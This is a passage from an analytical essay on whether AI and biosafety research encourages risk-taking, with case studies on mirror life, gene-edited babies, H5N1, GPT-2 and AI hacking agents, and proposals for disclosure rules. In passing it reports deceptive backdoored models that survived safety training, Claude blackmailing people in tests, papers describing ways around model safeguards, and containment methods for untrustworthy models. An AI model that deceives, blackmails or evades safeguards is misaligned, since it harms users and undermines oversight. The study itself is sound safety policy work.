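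Some safety findings spread to cautious and reckless companies alike, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did because it made chatbots easier to sell. Uneven adoption should therefore mainly be a problem for safety measures that cost money and do nothing for customers. But the findings that every developer will adopt are also the ones most likely to speed up development, so supporters of safety research face an awkward choice.

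The argument also assumes that reckless companies carry on at full speed when a cautious one slows down. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. This makes the industry somewhat safer, but much less so than if every company had to keep to that pace. Gan notes that this result depends on how companies share the commercial prize, and that rivals may not respond so helpfully.

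People who accept the uneven-adoption argument usually want more work on laws requiring safety measures, and most would rather not cut research to do it. Regulators need research to know what to require. The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on the speed of development. If Gan's model is right, the audits could make each system safer, but the companies would have as much reason to race as before.

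## Does the answer depend on whether the capability is already being built?

The answer plausibly depends entirely on timing. Before anyone has started building a capability, a paper about its dangers could give someone the idea, make the idea respectable, or persuade people to leave it alone. Once developers are building it as fast as they can, they already have the idea and have little restraint left for a paper to weaken. Research can then do more good than harm, because it can still protect people from the result.

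A developer can build a capability and still hold back. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, paused work on it, then released it with limits. Trammell's model suggests that safety work backfires mainly where fear of the danger is restraining someone, and fear can do that long before a capability exists or after customers are using it. The stage still matters because it determines which restraint a developer might give up. Before anyone builds the capability, restraint means not starting, while afterwards it means training more slowly or serving fewer users, and a new safeguard can lead the developer to stop doing either.

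### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) describes the fear that a mirror bacterium could evade immune systems, predators and most medicines, which are adapted to ordinary molecules, and spread through the natural world.

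In December 2024 a group of scientists warned against mirror life in the journal *Science* and published a 299-page technical report on the risks. They wrote that, unless compelling evidence showed otherwise, mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created" (quoted in Common Dreams). By rejecting built-in safeguards in advance, they left little room to argue that better containment would make the project acceptable. They also asked funders not to support the work.

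According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of these scientists had once regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds. So the research restrained some of the people best placed to build one. They didn't need to publish it to change their own minds, but publication matters for everyone else.

The wider response was fairly quick. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that one biosecurity expert was disappointed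 that there was no immediate moratorium.

In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to a wider policy on dangerous biology. The footnote most likely came from the 2024 warning. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post published the same day as the warning, says that most scientists who had considered mirror life had thought it would be harmless. But the policy does not stop privately funded work, and 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reports that no government has yet passed a law against mirror-life research.

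It is unclear whether everyone has stopped. Some signatories of the 2025 statement write in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has halted. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a RAND report, notes that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell and that some scientists may still pursue it. Both could be true if the laboratories stated that goal before the warning and have since dropped it.

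Specialists also disagree about how far restraint should go. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes a survey of professionals in which 27% wanted to ban research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure. Yet 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research.

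If Zhu is right, giving up mirror bacteria means losing very little. The field was small and poorly funded, nobody had a product to withdraw, and the scientists who issued the warning thought success was at least a decade away. But work on the parts continues. BBC Science Focus quotes a March 2026 finding by the United Nations' scientific advisory board that the ability to develop mirror life is growing, because laboratories have already built mirror enzymes and other components. Restraint will be harder to maintain when someone could complete the final step in a year or two.

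The warning also made public why a mirror bacterium might be deadly. RAND's researchers worry that someone could see such a bacterium as a controllable weapon, but they think secrecy is infeasible because the materials and skills are widely available. If a government had started a secret programme after reading the warning, outsiders might not find out for years.

### Did a cautious report help to produce gene-edited babies?

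In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited with a tool called CRISPR when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to infect cells. Scientists had argued for years about whether anyone should edit embryos this way, because the resulting children could pass the changes to their own children. At a 2015 summit the organisers had agreed that proceeding would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad consensus in society.

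In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a report on human genome editing. Critics of the report think He Jiankui took it as permission, and he did use it that way. In a hospital ethics application in March 2017, he wrote that the Academies had "for the first time" approved the idea of editing embryos to treat serious disease, according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*

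The committee was much more guarded, according to the National Academies' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed for Serious Conditions* (2017). It thought heritable editing was "not ready to be tried in humans", but that trials could be permissible in future, because "caution does not mean prohibition". It set seven criteria, including a lack of reasonable alternatives, good evidence on risks and benefits, rigorous oversight and continuing public input. The Academies also had no power to approve anything.

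He later told the bioethicist Alta Charo, one of the committee's chairs, that he had complied with all the criteria, but he plainly had not. The fathers had HIV, but doctors can already remove the virus from sperm, so He was only reducing the children's chance of catching it later in life, which people can prevent in other ways. He also sought no public input. The hospital has said that its ethics committee never met about the trial and that it suspected someone had forged the signatures on the approval. If so, the citation may not have persuaded any reviewers.

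Even people with no reason to twist the report's message could misread it. *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, by critics of the report, notes that *Science* called the report a yellow light and the technology site Ars Technica called it a green one. The committee had moved from the 2015 statement's "irresponsible unless" to "permissible if". Both phrases can describe the same conditions, but the second is easier to quote in an application.

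It is harder to say whether He would have stopped if the committee had called for a ban. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut believes the committee contributed to what happened by not drawing a clear enough line. Richard Hynes, who co-chaired the committee, replied that it was "straining the facts" to say the report gave He any licence. Charo asked whether anyone could truly believe a moratorium would have changed He's mind.

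The timeline in Cohen (2019), *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies*, mostly supports Charo. By January 2017, before the report came out, He Jiankui was already presenting work on the same gene in mice, monkeys and non-viable human embryos. In that talk he said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible", and about five weeks later he applied to do it. Two scientists who knew of his plans early on tried and failed to discourage him. Since he ignored the 2015 statement, his colleagues and his own stated principles, he would probably have ignored a ban too.

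But a ban might have affected the people around him. A publicist He employed counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing before the news broke. Some objected, while others welcomed the plan or did nothing. William Hurlbut, Benjamin's father and a bioethicist who tried to dissuade He, said afterwards that "people weren't clear what to do." If there had been a clear ban, one of those sixty might have reported He. In *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*, Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019) similarly put some of the blame on what leading American and British scientists said and did.

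In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. By then more scientists were calling for a moratorium. The organisers of the 2018 summit, however, had said it was time to define a responsible path towards trials, though they condemned trials as too risky for now.

Mirror bacteria and gene-edited babies were both unbuilt when people wrote about their risks, so the stage of development alone can't explain why the outcomes differed so much. CRISPR already worked, and one determined scientist with a fertility clinic could use it. A mirror bacterium would take years of work and a lot of money, which gives funders many chances to refuse. The people most likely to build one had helped write the warning.

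### When the research creates the danger

Some safety research creates a dangerous capability in order to study it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape from a laboratory or that someone would copy the method.

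A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which lasted about a year. The board changed its advice during the pause, and both papers had been published in full by June 2012. The researchers ended the pause in early 2013, saying that governments had had time to review their safety rules. The pause delayed further work, but the original experiments had already been done and their results still became public.

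The US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014 and allowed funding again in 2017 under a new review process. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, but Reason (2025) reports that the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect. The July 2026 policy goes further than any of these, barring federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society, for example by making a pathogen spread more easily or infect new hosts. Wain-Hobson, a critic of such work, says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that this covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

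The ban on funding came almost 15 years after the experiments, and the Covid pandemic came in between. The argument over whether that virus came from a laboratory made politicians much more worried about this research, so the ban is poor evidence that the flu papers led to restraint. The papers probably did start the modern debate. The voluntary pause is stronger evidence of their effect, because it followed the news of the experiments within months and covered the same work.

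The long delay did not produce a precise rule either. 虎嗅网 reports that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, thinks the new policy could prove too loose or too strict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, federal policy also generally doesn't cover privately funded research, apart from rules on particular dangerous agents.

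AI researchers can cross the same line. OpenAI's test of how well agents could attack software itself caused harm when it ended in the Hugging Face break-in. For mirror bacteria, RAND's researchers think that successfully creating one even once might make containment impossible. That would rule out building one to study it, whatever the benefits of the knowledge.

### Automated AI research and hacking

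Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of the people who develop them. Developers want this capability, and some have said so in their safety plans. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that OpenAI's 2023 plan for controlling advanced AI relied on building a roughly human-level automated safety researcher to help align more powerful systems. Google DeepMind's plan also emphasises that future AI could improve human oversight.

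Published tests probably didn't create this aim. Philosophers were discussing AI that improves AI long before there were any systems worth testing, and companies have obvious reasons to automate their most expensive work. But safety plans may have made the aim more respectable. A system that can do safety research can probably also do much of the research that makes models more capable, so a developer can present the same project as a precaution. By giving safety as a reason to build the capability, the developer signals unusually directly that building it is acceptable. OpenAI disbanded the team behind its plan in 2024, which makes it seem less likely that the plan was the company's main reason for wanting the capability.

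Offensive cyber capability has a different history. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general skill with software. If so, the company could have developed that ability without aiming for it. AISI made its tests harder as models improved, so in that sense the measurements followed the capability. Companies may have learned from published scores that customers would want a model for security work, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, but they would have learned the same from their own tests.

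The two capabilities also call for different kinds of restraint. A developer can limit who uses a hacking model, and outsiders can repair the software it might attack. But developers get much of the value of automated AI research by using it themselves, so limiting release does little to restrain that research. Restraint would have to apply inside the company, as with OpenAI's rule that a model must pass an alignment check before staff use it.

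### What good is a warning if nobody can stop?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum complicate the hypothesis by arguing that countries should not race to build AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking. Much technical safety research only helps if someone can slow or stop development when researchers find a problem, yet people who favour racing often expect that research to keep the race safe.

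They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. It is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Suppose the safety range reaches level 5 and the next model will be at level 6. An accurate evaluation would warn the developer that the next model is outside its safety range. That warning may prevent a disaster if the developer can wait at level 5 until safety research catches up, but it is of little use if the developer has to go ahead.

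This applies to tests for dangerous capabilities, audits of a model's goals, forecasts of AI progress and some defences. For instance, methods for containing an untrustworthy model work only up to a certain level of capability, so they eventually depend on someone keeping models below that level.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing leaves less time for safety research. If models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing development would slow safety research too. That may be true, but more time with each generation would still help unless faster progress speeds up safety work enough to make up for the lost time, and nobody knows how much safety work is needed.

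So the hypothesis holds up better for defence than for measurement. When every developer is already going at full speed, better safeguards cannot lead any of them to go faster, and repairs to vulnerable software protect people whatever the developers do. Measurement loses much of its value under the same conditions, but it keeps some because bad results can help outsiders prepare and may persuade a government to impose the restraint that companies lack.

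A company that exercises restraint can act on a bad test result, but it can also relax that restraint when a safeguard arrives. Safety researchers can't easily get one of these responses without the other.

### Is risk compensation more likely in 2026 than in 2024?

The answer probably does depend on whether the capability is already being built, at least for cyber capabilities. OpenAI already had its thresholds in 2024, but it did not pause over a model's hacking skill until August 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. It released that model in September, after strengthening its safeguards. A better cyber safeguard could therefore have determined a release date in 2026, though it would have made little difference to one in 2024.

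The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a good place to look for the effect. OpenAI has shelved its planned public release, so anyone who fixes the problems behind that decision could help get the model released. This would be good if the fix works well and bad if it only satisfies the company's tests. If OpenAI would have released the model on the same date without the fix, there would be no compensation.

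Still, the two years differ less than they seem to. A company with a rule to stop at a distant threshold looks unrestrained until it gets there. Researchers may also publish a technique years before a developer needs it, so work from 2024 could help end a pause in 2026. The answer therefore depends on whether the developer is holding back when it uses the research.

Restraint in 2026 is also uneven. Less cautious companies may be going as fast as before, so a new safeguard gives them little reason to speed up. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced were mostly short or covered only part of their work. If a developer would have resumed within a few weeks anyway, a safeguard can bring the risky work forward by only those few weeks. Compensation would be much larger if governments or companies agreed to a long slowdown that would end when safety research reached some target. Such an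 agreement could still be worth having, but companies would have a strong incentive to claim they had reached the target.

### Comparing the cases

The table shows what the revised hypothesis predicts for each case. The last column rates the evidence about the effects of the research, not the evidence about the danger.

| Stage when the research appeared | Existing restraint | Predicted effect | Case | Strength of evidence |
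|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbuilt and at least a decade away | Little, as few people saw a danger | A warning can prevent the work or attract someone to it | Mirror bacteria | Good that analysis changed some researchers' goals; moderate that publication changed funding |
| Not yet done, but within reach | A scientific consensus against it, with uneven laws | Conditions for approval may be taken as permission | Gene-edited babies | Strong that He cited the report; weak that it changed his decision |
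| Created by the research | Laboratory safety rules | Alarm may lead to a pause, but the danger already exists | H5N1 experiments | Good for the voluntary pause; weak for the 2026 policy |
| Under development as a stated aim | Partial and mostly internal | Safety plans may make the aim respectable; tests help only if someone can stop | Automated AI research | Weak |
| In use with restrictions | Limits on access and some pauses | Safeguards may lead to wider release | Offensive cyber capability | Moderate for GPT-6 Astra; weak for other models |

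Five hand-picked cases cannot establish a pattern, especially when all of them are famous. If a scientist read a warning and quietly dropped a project, or got a dangerous idea from a paper and never carried it out, there would be no case to study. Nobody has counted the warnings that had no effect. The documents also had different purposes, since the Academies' committee was setting conditions for a medical treatment, while the mirror-life scientists were asking people not to build something.

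The cases differ commercially as well as in their stage of development. Mirror bacteria are the earliest case and have the least money at stake, while hacking models are in use and highly profitable. Restraint might be easier early on, or it might just be easier when nobody is losing money. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow a capability that companies badly want but haven't built. AI systems with subjective experience might be one, if companies come to think that customers would pay for them.

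## Does the way the research is published change its effect?

Researchers who find something worrying about a capability have to decide how much detail to publish, when, and for whom. These choices affect how easily others can copy the work. It is less clear whether they affect how developers behave or what the public will accept.

### The GPT-2 experiment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company published a small version but withheld the larger ones, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt.

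OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 about three times larger than the first in May, one twice that size in August, and the full model in November. During the nine-month staged release, it gave outside researchers access to the withheld versions. A Cornell team asked people how credible they found the models' writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. Another team showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI still released the full model.

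Some other groups also withheld their models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 and knew of no public release of a full-size copy. Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, the fake-news model, had kept their largest models private. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

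This restraint did not last. Before OpenAI released the full model, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own version of the same size. They explained in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted others to be able to build on it, and that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to copy. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a "test case" of a full staged release.

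The announcement also drew attention to the possibility of misusing GPT-2, a small example of an attention hazard. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing how to misuse the model, which it attributed to media coverage. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. The attention was apparently harmless, though OpenAI could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

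The feared harms did not occur, perhaps because the delay helped or because GPT-2 was not very dangerous. The delay also had a limited effect on norms. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, developers mostly tested models, added safeguards and released them until Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in 2026. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release, had by then co-founded Anthropic, so his experience with GPT-2 may have influenced that decision. But Anthropic also had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had with GPT-2, because its model had already found thousands of serious software flaws.

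### Why AI differs from software

Both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of warning a software vendor about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan objected that such delays often last only about a month. Richard Socher of Salesforce first said that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous, but then argued that their dangers were a reason to publish them.

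Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software flaws can mislead. Disclosing a software flaw often works well because the vendor can write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, then send it to users automatically. AI misuse, however, often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch.

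This weakens one of the main ways publication could improve developers' conduct, which is by creating public pressure to fix problems sooner. If a researcher demonstrates convincing voice imitation, there may be no cheap fix, and the developer can either restrict its product and lose customers or keep selling it as it is.

A developer could offer a tool that detects AI-generated material, but this may not solve the problem either. Grover's makers found that after they filtered out the articles their detector could recognise, the rest were harder to detect. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's writing, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. Detecting fake voices might require someone to monitor private phone calls.

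Shevlane and Dafoe also ask who would have made a discovery without the publication. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers, so they may well discover what they need to defend their platforms anyway. The people who gain most from a paper can use its findings but could not have produced them. Shevlane and Dafoe mainly discuss deliberate misuse, but suggest their framework could also apply to people who neglect risks in favour of other goals. By that reasoning, a paper on automating AI research might teach a hurried competitor much more than it teaches the leading developer.

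The comparison with software works better for some of the dangers of 2026. When Mythos Preview finds a flaw in an operating system, the vendor can patch it in the usual way, but the model can still find other flaws.

### What do papers on AI hacking tell their readers?

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) reviewed what 54 papers reported about ethics. The papers presented AI agents that use language models to choose and carry out the steps of an attack on a computer system, usually for penetration testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

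| What the paper reported | Papers (of 54) |
|---|---|
| A benefit of the work for at least one group | 54 |
| Steps to prevent harm during the experiment | 49 |
| Recognition that others could misuse the work | 31 |
| Both positive and negative consequences | 24 |
| A specific countermeasure against misuse | 8 |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision | 4 |

A countermeasure counted as specific only if it involved reporting a newly found flaw or a way around a model's safeguards, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, or advising defenders about language-model attackers in particular. Eight papers included such a countermeasure, and seven of them were among the 31 that recognised possible misuse. Counting general advice, such as making systems more secure, raises the total to 17.

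Readers of the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed would learn that the agents are useful and that the researchers took care in the laboratory, but usually much less about protecting everyone else. They could easily conclude that building such agents is acceptable as long as the experiment is safe. But the review covered what the papers reported, not how readers reacted, so it doesn't show that anyone drew this conclusion. It also left out capability evaluations, such as AISI's tests, and the researchers may have taken precautions they didn't mention.

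Researchers who recognised a danger were not necessarily more secretive. Of the 54 papers, 27 released code or included prompts for carrying out attacks, and 19 of those mentioned possible misuse, compared with 12 of the other 27. Several leading security conferences introduced ethics requirements for 2026, but Happe and Cito doubt that these will close the gap, because researchers can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms without preventing any.

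The researchers also missed chances to help developers fix their safeguards. Nine papers described ways around a model's safeguards, but none mentioned reporting them to the company that provided the model. The companies could still have read the papers, but a private warning would have given them time to respond before attackers could learn the methods from the papers.

### How much should researchers publish?

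*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels, from full publication (L0) to delayed release (L3). The table compares these levels with publishing nothing, which is not on the ladder.

| Option | What researchers release | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication (L0) | Code, data where legal, tests and results | Anyone can check the work and press developers to act | Attackers and rivals can use it too |
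| Partial publication (L1) | Public material with dangerous details removed | The warning reaches everyone | Others may work out the missing details |
| Sharing with vetted groups (L2) | Sensitive material for approved testers | Experts can check dangerous claims | The public has to trust the people doing the vetting |
| Delayed release (L3) | The existence of the work and the reason for the delay, with the rest later | Defenders have time to prepare | Others may copy or leak the work first |
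| No publication | Nothing | It gives outsiders no new information to misuse | Nobody outside can check it or respond |

Leaks can quickly defeat a plan to release a model in stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself. Someone leaked the model after 12 days.

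Navaie wants a committee to approve each decision to withhold material. Its members would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and usually an outside expert. They would assess who could misuse the work, how much harm this could cause and whether a partial release would help, then choose a level of disclosure and say when to review it. They would also sign a public record of the decision, which anyone could challenge.

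This would make it harder for a company to hide embarrassing results by calling them dangerous. But the committee would only have to consider misuse, not whether a paper might make a capability seem acceptable or whether a test score might lead a close rival to take more risks.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes rules for research that creates deceptive systems. The rules, adapted from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs, assign each project a level from 1 to 4 based on the harm its methods could enable, whatever the researchers intend. Each project gets a score on five scales, including how many people it could affect and whether the harm is reversible, and the highest score determines its level.

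A program that bluffs in a poker-like game is at level 1. An experiment in which researchers hid deceptive behaviour in language models, and standard safety training failed to remove it, is at level 3. At level 2, researchers would have to discuss possible misuse and leave out some technical details. At level 3, they would also have to develop and publish ways to detect and reduce the deception, and get an outside review before publication. At level 4, they would also have to notify the government, undergo security audits and accept restrictions on what they publish.

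Starace and colleagues oppose banning this research because models can become deceptive without anyone training them to be. The level 3 rule would help defenders keep up, but it would also mean that many alarming papers came with a remedy. In Johanna's experiment, the hopeful article built less support for a pause than the frightening one, so a remedy might reassure readers more than it should.

### The case for keeping findings private

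The case for withholding research details is strongest when they could help someone build a weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study how AI helps with weapons development, or publish the results, may also accidentally violate security laws or treaties. They therefore often test AI on harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. This avoids spreading dangerous knowledge but leaves people very uncertain about how much AI increases the risk, so developers must choose safeguards based on weaker evidence.

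Researchers can sometimes share a test without sharing everything behind it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as a mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive. Navaie compares this selective sharing to the way drug companies publish trial results but not how they make the drug.

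Some people working on AI safety want much more secrecy. They argue that almost any insight into AI might speed up dangerous development, because more people and money go into making models capable than into making them safe. Others would keep private only the work that could significantly advance capabilities. Governments could also review research before publication. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses this option and cites American secrecy laws on nuclear weapons and patents as precedents.

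Keeping safety research private can prevent the public from taking a paper as a sign that dangerous AI capabilities are acceptable. But it may do little to prevent risk compensation, because a developer that privately fixes a problem can still use the fix to justify releasing a model. Secrecy also gives outsiders less chance to discover that the fix is weak.

### The case against closed laboratories

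The way safety research is published matters more as companies do more of the research themselves, a trend described in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. In *On closed-door AI safety research*, a participant in the MATS research training programme argues that when safety work isn't published, researchers duplicate each other's efforts and other companies can build more capable models without the best protections.

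The post collects accounts of what companies withhold. A former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that the company left most of its safety work unpublished. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI, and former researchers said the company was particularly cautious about results that made its Gemini models look less safe than rivals' models. Two Anthropic researchers said their company generally favoured publishing but weighed the benefits against the drawbacks. The post's author thinks that ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished work.

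A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish about a problem "without also publishing a solution". This is one anonymous person's account, but if it is typical, the public record will look more hopeful than what the company knows. Readers could then become too accepting of a capability even if every published paper is accurate.

Companies can also suffer for being open. When Anthropic published tests in which its Claude model blackmailed people or reported users to the authorities, one commenter on the post complained that news articles vilified the model and punished the company for its honesty. Another thought Anthropic had presented the reporting of users as a desirable feature, and a third replied by quoting the company's description of it as among "more concerning extremes". Even a fairly clear warning in a long technical report may not reach readers.

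Companies might share more if they could share privately with their rivals. The post suggests using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for this. After a reader objected, its author acknowledged not having checked how effective the group was. Private sharing could spread safeguards without causing bad publicity, but it would exclude the public and most independent researchers.

### Could different wording help?

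Some experimental evidence supports avoiding optimistic summaries, though it doesn't come from AI research. In the 2019 experiment, describing geoengineering optimistically weakened support for cutting emissions, but so did describing it as disastrous, so exaggerating the danger may not help either. Navaie's proposal that researchers match the strength of their claims to their evidence seems safer, though it is still only an idea.

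The evidence for stating what remains unsolved is more direct but still limited. In the experiment by Dreksler and colleagues, learning that an AI project had no safeguards greatly reduced people's support for it. But participants were told this bluntly, and a paragraph about limitations near the end of a paper may have much less effect. Navaie found a substantive discussion of limitations in nine of ten alignment papers, so asking researchers to include one would change little. He also proposes that they list their assumptions, known gaps and the evidence that would prove them wrong.

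*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that the worst behaviour testers find in a capability evaluation is usually only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave. The summary of an evaluation should include this limitation, because someone who reads only that a model passed its tests could easily miss it.

Researchers could also name the conditions under which nobody should build a capability. The evidence that this helps comes from individual cases rather than experiments. The warning about mirror bacteria made not building them the default, whereas He Jiankui treated a list of conditions for editing human embryos as permission to do it. So "do not build this unless" may be safer wording than "this may be acceptable if".

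Developers are less likely than the public to be swayed by a summary, because they can read the whole paper and run their own tests. But a specific condition could influence them if they adopt it in advance. OpenAI did this with the Critical threshold that led it to pause work on Astra.
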